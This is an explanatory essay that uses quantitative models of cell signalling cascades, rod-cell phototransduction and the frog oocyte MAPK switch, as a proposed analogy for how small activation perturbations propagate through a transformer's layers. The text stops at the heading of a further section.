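# Cell signalling cascades as a model for how small activation changes grow into behavioural shifts in AI systems

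## What is an amplification cascade, and why compare a language model to one?

Cell signalling is the process by which a living cell detects something in its surroundings, such as a hormone, a nutrient or light, and changes its activity in response. The detector is usually a receptor, a protein that changes shape when the right molecule binds to it or, in the eye, when light strikes it. A receptor is one molecule, but a useful response may need thousands or millions of molecules to change. Many cells therefore use an amplification cascade, a chain of reactions in which each activated molecule activates many molecules of the next kind. Blood clotting and the detection of dim light both work this way.

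A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. While processing an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A small change to these numbers can alter what the model writes. The change passes through dozens of layers of computation before it affects the text, and each layer works on the output of the one before, much like the steps of a cascade. If the likeness is close, the methods biologists use to follow a signal step by step might help engineers trace a shift in behaviour to its source, or catch it early. Otherwise, these methods will lead engineers to look in the wrong places.

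### From one photon to an electrical signal

The rod cell, which the eye uses to see in dim light, contains one of the best-measured cascades in biology. The cell's light-sensitive part is a cylinder packed with membrane discs. In darkness, a steady electric current, about 18 picoamperes in models of the mouse rod, flows into this cylinder through channels in its outer membrane. A small molecule called cyclic GMP holds these channels open. Light causes cyclic GMP to be broken down, so channels close and the current falls.

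Lamb and Kraft (2020) quantify each step in *A quantitative account of mammalian rod phototransduction with PDE6 dimeric activation*. A photon strikes the receptor, rhodopsin, which takes on an active shape. The active rhodopsin drifts in the disc membrane, collides with molecules of a second protein, transducin, and switches them on at a rate of 1,250 per second. A rhodopsin stays active for only 68 milliseconds on average, so it activates about 84 transducins.

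The transducins then bind to phosphodiesterase, the enzyme that destroys cyclic GMP, and the number of active molecules falls at this step. A phosphodiesterase needs two transducins to do much, because with one it has less than 2.5 per cent of its full activity. In Lamb and Kraft's simulations, the number of fully active phosphodiesterases peaks at 23.8. *Implications of dimeric activation of PDE6 for rod phototransduction* (Lamb, Heck and Kraft, 2018) gives a breakdown of the transducins in an earlier version of the model. Of the 68 produced by the time of the peak, 13 had already switched off, 36 were bound in pairs to 18 phosphodiesterases, 17 were bound singly to others and did almost nothing, and 2 were still unbound.

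The count rises again at the next step, because each active phosphodiesterase destroys many molecules of cyclic GMP. *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells* (Bray, 1995) gives a total of 100,000 for a single rhodopsin. That figure rests partly on work with amphibian rods, which are several times wider than a mammal's. Lamb and Kraft's parameters imply a smaller total for the mouse. Each active enzyme destroys roughly a thousand molecules per second, so the two dozen enzymes destroy several thousand in all before they shut down.

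In the last step, some of the channels close as the level of cyclic GMP falls, and the current drops by 3.8 per cent, or 0.7 picoamperes. This drop is the whole electrical effect of one photon. It is small, but the rod produces it reliably enough for the next cell to use.

These numbers are less certain than their precision implies. In *cGMP in mouse rods*, Gross, Pugh and Burns (2015) describe the same chain with a much slower first step.

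| Estimate | Transducins activated per second | Active life of rhodopsin | Transducins in all | Active phosphodiesterases at peak | Fall in current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | about 350 | about 40 ms | about 14 (rate times lifetime) | about 10 | not given |
| Lamb and colleagues | 1,000 | 68 ms | 68 | 18.0 | 4.3% |
| Lamb and Kraft | 1,250 | 68 ms | 84 | 23.8 | 3.8% |

Other published rates range from about 140 to about 800 per second. *Mathematical analysis of phototransduction reaction parameters in rods and cones* (Takeda, Sato and colleagues, 2022) quotes 140 for a model based on carp, and the review *Small-Molecule Ligands of Rhodopsin and Their Therapeutic Potential in Retina Degeneration* gives 800. Species and temperature account for some of the spread. Lamb and Kraft base their case for the high figure on responses to bright flashes. Once a flash has closed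 every channel, more light can only lengthen the response, and in mouse rods the relation between brightness and duration bends at 4,000 to 5,000 activated rhodopsins. With the older rates of 300 to 350 per second, the bend should come at 12,000 to 20,000. The argument is good, but it depends on the rest of the model being right.

When Lamb and Kraft raised the transducin rate, they also cut the assumed activity of each phosphodiesterase by nearly a third, so that the final current would still match experiments. The overall gain is much better known than how much each step contributes, though estimates of it still vary a little. The modelling paper *Pepperberg plot*, for example, gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent for the share of open channels that one photon closes.

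### Two meanings of amplification

"Amplification" has so far meant a growing number of molecules. Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen (2013), in *Ultrasensitive response motifs*, point out that biologists also use the word for something quite different, a growing percentage change. The measure of this is the response coefficient, the percentage change in output per one per cent change in input:

R = (ΔY / Y) ÷ (ΔX / X)

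where X is the input, Y the output, and the changes are small. If R is 1 the output keeps pace with the input. Above 1, percentage changes grow; below 1, they shrink.

A cascade can multiply the number of molecules without enlarging a percentage change in its input. Suppose each active X switches on 100 molecules of Y, and each Y switches on 100 of Z. Ten X then produce 100,000 Z, and eleven produce 110,000. The cascade multiplies the count by 10,000, but 10 per cent more input still gives 10 per cent more output, so R is exactly 1.

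Real steps usually do worse, because they saturate: the response levels off once the input is large enough to use the available capacity. For the ordinary saturating curve,

Y = Y_max · X / (K + X),

where K is the input that gives half the maximum, the response coefficient works out as K / (K + X). That is below 1 for any input above zero, and equals one half when X = K. Response coefficients multiply along a chain, so two such steps, each running at half capacity, give R = 0.25. A 4 per cent rise at the receptor then arrives as a 1 per cent rise at the far end, however many molecules have joined in on the way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a cascade is unlikely to manage even a proportional response unless some of its steps are steeper than this ordinary curve, a property called ultrasensitivity.

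Background activity also shrinks percentage changes, as it does in rod cells. Even in the dark, phosphodiesterase destroys cyclic GMP, with a rate constant of 4.0 per second in Lamb and Kraft's model. The two dozen enzymes that one photon activates add about 0.4 to that. Doubling their number would raise the total from 4.4 to 4.8, so a 100 per cent increase in the signal would increase the rate constant by 9 per cent.

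The channels win some of this back. Several molecules of cyclic GMP have to bind before a channel opens, and at the low concentrations found in a living rod the current varies as the cube of the concentration:

J / J_dark = (cG / cG_dark)³

Here J is the current and cG is the concentration of cyclic GMP. A 1 per cent fall in cyclic GMP therefore cuts the current by about 3 per cent, so R is close to 3. The ratio is smaller for larger changes. A 20 per cent fall cuts the current by 49 per cent, or 2.4 times as much. Gross and colleagues note that the local fall in mouse rods stays below 15 per cent, so the cell keeps most of the amplification. If the fall were spread evenly along the rod, about 1.3 per cent would be enough to produce the whole single-photon response.

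The phosphodiesterase step loses molecules, as the count above shows, but it enlarges percentage changes because two transducins have to bind to the same enzyme. When Lamb and colleagues cut the transducin rate in their simulation by 60 per cent, from 1,000 to 400 per second, the peak number of active enzymes fell by 74 per cent, from 18.0 to 4.7. So a report that a step "amplifies" is unclear unless it specifies which quantity grew.

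### How the cell switches the signal off

Each active molecule in the rod stays active for a limited time, and these lifetimes set the gain as much as the activation rates do. An enzyme called rhodopsin kinase attaches phosphate groups to active rhodopsin, and a protein called arrestin then binds to the rhodopsin and stops it from activating more transducin. Transducin is active while it holds a molecule of GTP and shuts itself off by breaking that molecule apart, after which the phosphodiesterase returns to its inhibited state. Another enzyme, guanylate cyclase, makes more cyclic GMP, which reopens the channels.

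Calcium feedback speeds up the recovery. Calcium ions carry part of the dark current, and a pump in the membrane continually removes them. When channels close, calcium stops entering but the pump keeps running, and the falling calcium level speeds up guanylate cyclase. Gross and colleagues describe mice that lack the proteins linking calcium to this enzyme. In these mice, single-photon responses are three to four times as large as normal and peak at about 320 milliseconds instead of 125. The feedback also makes responses more even, because a rhodopsin that stays active too long triggers stronger feedback. If rhodopsin shut off in one random step and nothing corrected for it, the standard deviation of the response size would equal the mean; measured values are 0.2 to 0.4 of the mean.

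The shut-off sometimes fails. In monkey rods, about one in 400 activated rhodopsin molecules stays active for several seconds, close to a hundred times the normal duration, and the current stays reduced for that whole time.

Transducins also switch on without a photon. Lamb and colleagues estimate from the electrical noise of mouse rods in darkness that this happens 2,500 to 4,500 times per second in each cell. Only 10 to 40 phosphodiesterases per second become fully active as a result, because a stray transducin rarely meets an enzyme that already has another bound to it. Thousands of equally small internal changes therefore die out every second in a cascade that responds to a single photon. Similarly, we can't infer how sensitive a neural network is to one kind of small change from its sensitivity to another.

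### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. At each token's position, this vector starts a running total called the residual stream, to which every later stage adds its output.

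The stream then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. At each position it computes how much weight to give that token and every earlier one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads there. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the usual design, with x for the stream, a layer carries out two additions:

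x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

Norm stands for normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size before it enters a block. Each block's output therefore depends on the vector's direction, meaning the proportions among its numbers, and hardly at all on its length. A change of fixed size has less effect when the vector is longer.

After the last layer the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

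p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software running the model then picks one token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of writing takes several hundred of these rounds.

To measure the effect of a small change, called a perturbation, researchers compare two runs of a language model that are identical except for that change. They can subtract one run's residual stream from the other's at any layer to see how large the difference has become. Biologists cannot do this with a rod cell, where even the light needed for imaging would set off the cascade.

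### Bray's comparison, and the reverse

The biologist Dennis Bray compared cell signalling to neural networks long before language models existed. In a 1990 paper, he described signalling inside cells as a "parallel distributed process", a phrase then in use for neural networks. He developed the idea at length in a 1995 review, where he argued that the main job of many proteins is to transfer and process information. A protein that several enzymes can modify combines many inputs into one output, much as an artificial neuron does, and evolution plays the part of training. As an illustration, Bray described a simulated circuit of two receptors and one target protein. The program changed the circuit's seven rate constants at random and kept any change that moved the response closer to a chosen curve. From a variety of starting points, it always arrived at the same kind of solution.

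Bray also listed specific ways the comparison fails. Protein networks have no well-defined boundaries, their units are not all equivalent, their reactions run on very different timescales, and their signals travel by diffusion. The review adds that cells seldom need as much amplification as a cascade could give them, and that signalling chains often contain steps that reduce the signal.

All of this uses neural networks to explain cells, and using a cell's cascade to explain a neural network is a separate proposal. Similar proposals may already be in print, but Bray's papers don't support this one because they are about whether proteins can compute, not how a disturbance travels through a trained model. The proposal is best treated as a hypothesis, with the parts matched as follows.

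| In the rod | Proposed counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| The cell in darkness, with its steady current | The run without the perturbation |
| The photon | The perturbation |
| Rhodopsin, the receptor | The layer, token position and direction at which the change enters the residual stream |
| Transducin and phosphodiesterase, the relay steps | Later layers, each of which reads the altered stream and adds an altered output |
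| Cyclic GMP, which carries the signal to many channels | The residual stream and attention, which carry the change to many blocks and positions |
| The channels and the current | The logits and the choice of a token |
| The message to the next nerve cell | The text, and the behaviour it amounts to |
| Arrestin, transducin's timer, calcium feedback | No obvious match; perhaps normalization, or layers that write an opposing change |

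The hypothesis can be tested by measuring a perturbation's gain at each layer, which is the size of the change going out divided by the size of the change coming in. It holds that these gains multiply into a large total, and that this total explains why a small internal change can shift behaviour.

Even in theory, only part of the biology carries over to a transformer. A rod cell recruits more molecules at each step, but the residual stream at a given position has the same number of entries at every layer. The difference between two runs can still grow in length, though it may not grow as a percentage of the stream. Suppose a difference of length 1 in a stream of length 100 becomes, some layers later, a difference of length 3 in a stream of length 300. The gain is 3, but the difference is still 1 per cent of the stream, so after normalization the change reaching the next block is no larger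 than before.

The comparison is weakest in the bottom row of the table. An activated molecule in the rod soon stops acting by itself, but whatever a transformer block adds to the residual stream stays in the sum unless a later block adds its opposite. The token a model chooses also becomes part of its next input, whereas a rod's response to a photon doesn't produce another photon. A change that has faded from the model's activations may therefore still have left a different word in the text.

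## What makes a cell's cascade switch-like, and how well can it be predicted?

The current in a rod cell falls gradually as more photons arrive and more channels close. But some cellular responses are useful only when complete. A cell that stopped halfway through dividing would be worse off than one that never started, so the cascade that triggers division has to turn a gradual signal into an all-or-nothing response.

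Much of what biologists know about such switches comes from the mitogen-activated protein kinase (MAPK) cascade, which is found in yeast, plants and animals. It has three kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. In frog egg cells these are Mos, MEK1 and MAPK. Mos activates MEK1 by phosphorylating it, MEK1 does the same to MAPK, and MAPK acts on many other proteins. Enzymes called phosphatases remove the phosphates, so the share of kinase that is active at each level depends on the balance between kinase and phosphatase.

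### Why two ordinary steps make no switch

A kinase can handle only one molecule of its target protein, or substrate, at a time. Its speed therefore levels off when substrate is plentiful, as the Michaelis-Menten equation describes:

rate = k_cat · s · x / (K_M + x)

Here s is the active kinase concentration, x is the substrate concentration, k_cat is the number of substrate molecules one kinase converts per second at full speed, and K_M is the substrate concentration at which it runs at half speed. When x is far below K_M, the kinase is idle most of the time and the rate is nearly proportional to both s and x.

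Biocircuits' *Signaling cascades can give ultrasensitivity*, a chapter of an online textbook, starts from this simple case. Let x1 be the concentration of a protein's active, phosphorylated form and x1tot the total concentration of the protein. The kinase adds to x1 and the phosphatase takes away from it:

dx1/dt = k₊ · s · (x1tot − x1) − k₋ · x1

At steady state the two terms are equal, which gives x1 = x1tot · s / (K + s), with K = k₋ / k₊. Measuring s in units of K simplifies this to

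x1 = x1tot · s / (1 + s)

This is the ordinary saturating curve. It levels off because nearly all the protein already carries a phosphate, while the kinase is still working far below its top speed. A cycle can also saturate because its enzymes have more protein than they can process at once, which makes the response steeper instead.

Now let the active protein serve as the kinase for a protein 2, whose cycle has the same form:

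x2 = x2tot · x1 / (1 + x1)

with x1 measured in units of this cycle's own K. Substituting the expression for x1 and multiplying top and bottom by (1 + s) gives

x2 = x2tot · x1tot · s / (1 + s + x1tot · s)

(The textbook chapter misprints x1tot as x2tot in the numerator here.) The result is another ordinary saturating curve. Its maximum is x2tot · x1tot / (1 + x1tot), and it reaches half of that at s = 1 / (1 + x1tot). With x1tot = 10, the half-way point moves from s = 1 to s = 1/11, so the longer chain responds to a signal eleven times weaker, but its curve is no steeper.

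Ferrell and Ha (2014), in *Ultrasensitivity part III*, follow a signal through three such steps. They start with an 81-fold rise in input and centre each step on the range it receives, which gives the largest possible change in output. The active share of the first protein rises 9-fold, from 0.1 to 0.9, while the second protein's rises 3-fold and the third's only 1.7-fold. Each extra step shifts the overall response curve to the left, so more of the same input range falls on its flat upper part.

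### How to measure steepness

Biologists usually describe the steepness of a whole curve by its Hill coefficient,

n_H = log 81 / log(EC90 / EC10)

where EC10 and EC90 are the inputs that produce 10 and 90 per cent of the maximum response. The curve s / (1 + s) reaches 10 per cent at s = 1/9 and 90 per cent at s = 9. That is an 81-fold rise, so its coefficient is 1. Turned round, the formula says that the input must rise by a factor of 81^(1/n_H) to take the output from 10 to 90 per cent. The factor is 9 for a coefficient of 2, about 2.4 for a coefficient of 5, and about 1.13 for a coefficient of 35. In the last case a 13 per cent rise in the signal is enough to turn the response on.

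The Hill coefficient takes its name from the Hill function, a formula that A. V. Hill devised to describe how haemoglobin binds oxygen:

Y = Y_max · Xⁿ / (Kⁿ + Xⁿ)

For this function the response coefficient works out as

R = n · (1 − Y / Y_max)

The relative sensitivity of a Hill curve with coefficient n is close to n when the output is tiny, n/2 when the output is half its maximum, and close to zero when the output is near its maximum. A curve with a Hill coefficient of 5 is therefore very sensitive at low inputs and insensitive at high ones.

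A response curve can look steep without amplifying percentage changes at any point. Zhang and colleagues note that background activity can remove this amplification completely while the curve keeps its S shape. For example, if a Hill function with n = 2 has a constant background equal to a quarter of its height added to it, the response coefficient never exceeds 0.76, so every percentage change in input produces a smaller percentage change in output. Zhang and colleagues recommend the response coefficient as the more reliable measure.

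### Where the steepness comes from

MEK1 and MAPK are fully active only when they carry two phosphates, and this makes their response steeper. If both phosphorylations have the same rate constants, then at steady state the protein with one phosphate is s times as abundant as the protein with none, and the protein with two is s times as abundant again. The three forms are in the ratio 1 : s : s², so the active share is

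x1 / x1tot = s² / (1 + s + s²)

At low s, doubling the signal quadruples the output. But the Hill coefficient of the whole curve is only about 1.36, because the response coefficient, (2 + s) / (1 + s + s²), falls to 1 by s = 1. The argument holds only if the kinase releases the protein between the two phosphorylations, because attaching both phosphates in one encounter would count as a single step.

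Adding more sites sharpens the response only to a limited degree. *The stochastic behavior of a molecular switching circuit with feedback* (Krishnamurthy, Smith and colleagues, 2007) derives the limit for a very large number of sites. The fully phosphorylated share is then zero for any s up to 1, and 1 − 1/s above that. The share starts to rise abruptly but approaches its maximum slowly, passing 10 per cent at s = 1.11 and 90 per cent at s = 10, which gives a Hill coefficient of 2.

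Overloaded enzymes can make the response much steeper. Goldbeter and Koshland (1981), in *An amplified sensitivity arising from covalent modification in biological systems*, analysed a cycle in which both the kinase and the phosphatase have more substrate than they can handle, so each works at its top speed until its substrate runs low. If the kinase's top speed is slightly higher than the phosphatase's, phosphorylated protein builds up until the unphosphorylated form is so scarce that the kinase slows down to match. A small advantage in speed therefore converts nearly all the protein. This effect is called zero-order ultrasensitivity because chemists call a rate "zero-order" when it doesn't depend on the amount of substrate.

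The effect follows from the Michaelis-Menten equation. Let w be the phosphorylated share, V1 and V2 the top speeds of kinase and phosphatase, and κ the K_M of each enzyme divided by the total amount of substrate. At steady state

V1 · (1 − w) / (κ + 1 − w) = V2 · w / (κ + w)

Solving for V1 / V2 at w = 0.9 and at w = 0.1, and dividing one by the other, gives

EC90 / EC10 = 81 · [(κ + 0.1) / (κ + 0.9)]²

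| κ (half-speed concentration ÷ total substrate) | Rise in kinase needed to go from 10% to 90% | Hill coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 81-fold | 1 |
| 1 | 27-fold | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.2-fold | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.18-fold | 26 |

The steepness has no upper limit as κ approaches zero. When both enzymes are saturated, the cycle is extremely sensitive near the point where their speeds match, so an 18 per cent error in the amount of kinase could put a forecast at the wrong end of the curve. This counts against the idea that saturation makes cells' cascades predictable.

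Living cells may not often meet these conditions. The Michaelis-Menten treatment approximates the cycle well only if both enzymes are far scarcer than their substrate. Jeynes-Smith and Araujo consider that unlikely in many signalling networks (*Ultrasensitivity and bistability in covalent-modification cycles with positive autoregulation*, 2021). In budding yeast, kinases and phosphatases often outnumber the proteins they act on. *Properties of cell signaling pathways and gene expression systems* attributes the steepness of the frog's MAPK cascade mainly to double phosphorylation in which the kinase releases its target between the two steps.

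Zhang and colleagues list several other sources of steepness, including positive feedback and titration. In titration, decoy molecules bind the first part of the signal, so the response begins only once the decoys are full.

### Response coefficients multiply along the chain

The multiplication rule holds for steep steps as well as ordinary ones because, as Ferrell and Ha note, it follows from the chain rule of calculus. For a cascade in which X activates Y and Y activates Z,

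R_total = R_Z · R_Y · R_X

The layers of a neural network follow the same rule, with matrices in place of single numbers. Each step's coefficient must be evaluated at its operating point, which is the input the step receives in the working cascade. A step with a Hill coefficient of 5 contributes a factor of nearly 5 near the bottom of its response curve, 2.5 at the middle, and close to 0 near the top.

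This explains why a step centred on its input range amplifies fold changes if its Hill coefficient (n) is above 2 and shrinks them if it is below 2. The average of R over such a range is n/2, so a 9-fold change stays 9-fold through any number of steps with n = 2. With n = 4, changes grow at each step. In Ferrell and Ha's example, a 1.7-fold change in input becomes 3-fold, then 9-fold, then 81-fold.

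Hill coefficients don't combine so simply, because each describes a whole curve and a cascade may use only part of it. Altszyler, Ventura and colleagues (2017), in *Ultrasensitivity in signaling cascades revisited*, give an exact formula for two steps,

n_H = 2 · ν1 · ν2

where ν is a step's average response coefficient over the inputs it receives while the output of the whole cascade goes from 10 to 90 per cent. The averages are taken on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 2 is there because the ordinary curve, with a Hill coefficient of 1, averages one half.

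If both steps follow Hill functions, the overall Hill coefficient can't exceed the product of their Hill coefficients. It equals the product when the upstream step can produce far more output than the downstream step needs, because the upstream step then operates at the bottom of its curve, where its response coefficient is highest. If the upstream step can barely half-activate the next one, it has to operate closer to its maximum output, and the overall coefficient falls below the product whenever the downstream step has a coefficient above 1. For example, if both steps have coefficients of 2 and the upstream maximum is so low that the downstream step just squares its input, the overall coefficient is 2.4, compared with a product of 4.

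When the steps have response curves of other shapes, the cascade's overall coefficient can exceed the product of their separate Hill coefficients. This happens when a step is steeper over the range the cascade uses than its own Hill coefficient implies. For example, double phosphorylation has a response coefficient close to 2 at low input, although its Hill coefficient is 1.36. When two such steps follow one another and the upstream protein is plentiful, the overall coefficient approaches 2 × 2 × 0.68, or 2.7, while the product of the separate coefficients is only 1.85. Altszyler and colleagues find that this can also happen in cycles where the phosphatase is overloaded and the kinase isn't.

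Predicting how steeply the whole cascade responds therefore requires knowing the amount of each protein as well as each step's Hill coefficient, because the amounts determine which part of each step's response curve the cascade uses.

### The all-or-none egg cell

An immature egg cell, or oocyte, of the African clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* can stay in an arrested state for months. When the hormone progesterone reaches it, the oocyte begins to make the protein Mos. Mos activates MEK1, which activates MAPK, and the oocyte matures into an egg ready for fertilization. Each oocyte either matures or stays arrested, although the concentration of progesterone can take any value.

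To test how much of the switch comes from the cascade alone, Chi-Ying Huang and James Ferrell added measured amounts of Mos to extracts from frog egg cells. They reported in 1996 that MAPK's response had a Hill coefficient of 4 to 5, so a 2.4-fold to 3-fold rise in Mos would take it from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum. MAPK responded more steeply than MEK1, one level above it, as expected from the multiplication rule.

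Ferrell and Eric Machleder then studied whole oocytes one at a time, and in 1998 reported a far steeper response, which average measurements had hidden. According to the Ferrell laboratory's Stanford web page, *Cell Fate, Biochemical Switches, and Xenopus Oocyte Maturation*, average MAPK phosphorylation across oocytes rises gently with progesterone and fits a Hill coefficient of 1, but each individual oocyte had either all of its MAPK phosphorylated or none. Oocytes with a shallow response would often have been caught part-way, so the rarity of intermediate cells sets a lower limit on the steepness. Ferrell and Machleder estimated the Hill coefficient at 35 or more, over ten times that of haemoglobin binding oxygen.

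Since each oocyte is a near-perfect switch but the average response has a Hill coefficient of 1, the oocytes' thresholds must vary widely. The dose that switches on 90 per cent of them is 81 times the dose that switches on 10 per cent. Someone who knows the average curve can predict how many oocytes will mature at a given dose, but not which ones.

An oocyte's all-or-none output comes from how its reactions are connected, particularly a loop in which active MAPK increases the production of Mos, which activates more MAPK. A single MAPK molecule is also close to a switch, since its active form is about 600,000 times as active as its inactive form. This does not explain the cell's behaviour, because an oocyte contains about 180 billion MAPK molecules and any fraction of them could be active. The rates at which enzymes activate and inactivate them also vary continuously.

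Ferrell and Machleder checked this by injecting Mos into oocytes treated with cycloheximide, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. This breaks the loop because the oocyte can't make new Mos. Many of the treated oocytes settled at intermediate levels of MAPK phosphorylation, and the Hill coefficient fell to about 3, similar to that in the extracts.

### How feedback gives two stable states

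A loop in which a protein promotes its own activation can have two stable states at the same input, a property called bistability. The cell's history then decides which of them it is in. Ferrell and Ha illustrate this with a model of one protein. With x as the active share,

dx/dt = (input + 2 · f(x)) · (1 − x) − x

The term before the minus sign is the rate of activation. It includes the feedback f(x), which depends on how much of the protein is already active. The last term is the rate of inactivation. A steady state is any value of x at which the two rates are equal.

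Suppose first that the feedback is proportional, f(x) = x. With no input, the rates are equal at x = 0 and at x = 0.5, but zero isn't stable: if even a trace of the protein becomes active, activation outruns inactivation until x reaches 0.5. Such a loop has no reliable "off". Now make the feedback steep, with a Hill coefficient of 5:

f(x) = x⁵ / (0.5⁵ + x⁵)

Small amounts of active protein now produce almost no feedback, and solving the equation gives the following states.

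| Input | Stable "off" state | Threshold | Stable "on" state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.385 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 0.67 |

At an input of 0.2, a cell with x below 0.385 falls back to 0.17, and a cell with x above 0.385 climbs to 0.63. As the input rises, the "off" state and the threshold move towards each other, meet and disappear. At an input of 0.4, only the "on" state is left, so the cell moves there. If the input then returns to zero, x falls only to 0.56, which is still above the threshold, so the cell stays on indefinitely.

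All the rates in this model change smoothly. A slight rise in input causes a large change only because it eliminates the steady state the cell was in. Steep feedback can produce this result, but Ferrell and Ha note that proportional feedback can too if the enzyme that inactivates the protein saturates, so saturation helps to make the switch here as well.

### What upsets a prediction from the parts

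In principle, a biologist could predict what a cell will do by measuring each step of the cascade in a test tube and combining the response curves, but several features of real cells make this harder.

Each kinase has to bind its substrate to act on it, and while bound it can't do anything else. Altszyler and colleagues call this sequestration and note that it makes a cascade's response less steep. It can also change a step's behaviour so much that a curve measured for that step in isolation no longer applies. Binding also produces the threshold in titration, so it can make some responses steeper and others flatter.

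Binding also lets a downstream protein affect the step above it, an effect that engineers call retroactivity. A small calculation shows how large it can be. Suppose that active MEK1 binds to MAPK, that the phosphatase can reach only the unbound MEK1, and that for every free molecule of active MEK1 there are λ bound ones. Treating MEK1 as an ordinary one-site protein for simplicity, the total active share is no longer s / (1 + s) but

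(1 + λ) · s / (1 + (1 + λ) · s)

With λ = 9, a tenth of the usual signal activates half the MEK1. But at most a tenth of the MEK1 can be both active and free, and MEK1 takes ten times as long to switch off after the signal stops. These effects occur without any change to MEK1 or its own enzymes. A transformer processing a piece of text doesn't have this problem, because later layers can't alter what earlier layers have already computed.

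The Michaelis-Menten equation leaves out bound molecules because it assumes there are few of them. Jeynes-Smith and Araujo tested how this assumption affects the model's predictions when a protein promotes its own activation. The simplified model predicts bistability for some values of the constants and an almost vertical curve for others. They then modelled every binding step for two mechanisms. Depending on the mechanism, these detailed models could produce switches that never turn off again or a response that falls when there is too much of a component. The simplified model produced neither. They conclude that it is inadequate for predicting enzyme reactions with this kind of added regulation. Better measurements of the constants would not correct the error, because it concerns which kinds of behaviour are possible.

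Negative feedback makes a prediction from the forward chain wrong, but it can make the cell itself more regular. Let R be the response coefficient of the chain without feedback, and suppose that a 1 per cent rise in output lowers the effective input by f per cent. The response coefficient with feedback is

R / (1 + f · R)

With R = 4 and f = 1, the response is 0.8, a fifth of what the forward chain alone would give. If R ranges from 3 to 5 across cells, the response ranges only from 0.75 to 0.83. Leaving out the loop therefore leads to a large overestimate, but once the loop is included, a rough value of R is enough to predict the response.

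Genetically identical cells differ considerably. Jeschke, Baumgärtner and Legewie (2013), in *Determinants of Cell-to-Cell Variability in Protein Kinase Signaling*, cite measurements in which the amount of each signalling protein varies about threefold from cell to cell. They modelled a cascade of five ordinary steps. When the signal is weak, its output is proportional to the product of five kinase concentrations divided by the product of four phosphatase concentrations, so variation in each of these nine proteins adds to the variation in output. In the model, a cell at the 75th percentile of output has 4.1 times the output of a cell at the 25th. Giving every cell the same amount of one of the nine proteins would reduce that ratio only to 3.8.

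Their simulations of 1,000 cells also showed a trade-off. If the phosphatases are weak, a strong signal activates nearly all of the last kinase in every cell, so the maximum response depends only on how much of that kinase there is. But the signal needed to reach half the maximum then depends on many proteins and varies widely between cells. With strong phosphatases, this half-way point depends only on how tightly the receptor binds the signal, so it is the same in all cells, but the maximum varies. No choice of rate constants makes both consistent across cells, though negative feedback reduces the variation in both together. Some steep cascades are robust without it.

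A steep response amplifies fluctuations in the signal. At the middle of a curve with a Hill coefficient of 5, the response coefficient is 2.5, so a 2 per cent fluctuation in input becomes a 5 per cent fluctuation in output. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe the "chatter" that results when a signal wavers around the threshold of a steep but single-state switch. A bistable circuit avoids this because it turns on at one input level and off at a lower one.

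Random collisions between molecules can still flip a bistable circuit from one state to the other. The oocyte's switch is strong enough to stay in one state, but the Stanford page gives an artificial switch in bacteria as an example of one that can drift between its states. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model, the number of molecules strongly affects how long the circuit stays in each state. It can also determine whether the circuit has two states at all. In one version, adding more of the same protein makes the circuit bistable, and adding still more makes it lose bistability.

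Predicting the response also requires knowing the cascade's constants. *Properties of cell signaling pathways and gene expression systems* describes a detailed model of the oocyte's cascade with 22 molecular species and 37 parameters. The modellers had to estimate each parameter or extract it from experiments. Some parameters affect predictions much more than others. BioNumbers' *Predicted Hill coefficients for MAPK cascade components* quotes Huang and Ferrell's finding that the predicted steepness of MAPK depended more on the assumed concentration of MEK1 than on that of any other enzyme in the cascade. An error in that concentration carries over directly into the predicted steepness.

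*Signal Response Sensitivity in the Yeast Mitogen-Activated Protein Kinase Cascade* describes 10,000 runs of a yeast model, each with some parameters chosen at random. The steepness of the response in each run was measured by fitting a Hill coefficient. The coefficients fell into two groups with a clear gap between them. Weak binding produced the group with coefficients above 2.5, and tight binding produced the other. The equations alone therefore don't determine the steepness, but knowing how tightly the proteins bind would narrow it down considerably, even without exact values for the other parameters.

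### Predictions that hold up

Predictions about which part of a circuit matters have done better than predictions of exact numbers. If the loop from MAPK to Mos keeps the oocyte mature, then removing progesterone should have no effect, and breaking the loop should make the change reversible. As predicted, the Ferrell laboratory found that oocytes stayed mature for many hours after the progesterone was washed away, and that blocking Mos production made MAPK activation reversible.

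The theory also predicts that bistable circuits will contain steep components. After experiments had shown that the circuit that starts cell division in frog eggs is bistable, researchers measured two of its parts. The enzyme Cdc25C responded with a Hill coefficient of about 11, and the kinase Wee1 with one of about 3.5. Ferrell and Ha also report a test in which researchers built feedback circuits in the bacterium *E. coli*. The researchers expected a circuit with two interlocking loops to be bistable over a wider range of inputs than a circuit with one. The single-loop circuits were bistable over 4-fold and 12-fold ranges, and the double-loop circuit over a roughly 480-fold range. They could predict the direction of the effect from the wiring, without a full set of rate constants.

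Saturation puts a predictable upper limit on the response, because a cell can't activate more MAPK than it has. But one can't infer the threshold from that limit, and the threshold is usually what one wants to know about a switch.

Some cells have predictable thresholds. Yeast cells grow a projection towards a mating partner when they detect its pheromone. Three studies that Jeschke and colleagues cite found that a population goes from no cells having projections to all cells having them within a 2-fold, 4-fold or 5-fold rise in pheromone. In the frog oocytes, by contrast, even the middle 80 per cent of thresholds span an 81-fold range. Jeschke and colleagues' generic five-step cascades all saturate, yet they vary much more than the yeast pathway unless they meet extra conditions, such as suitable feedback. The regularity of the yeast response must therefore come from something more specific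 than saturation.

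## Does a small change grow or fade as it passes through a model's layers?

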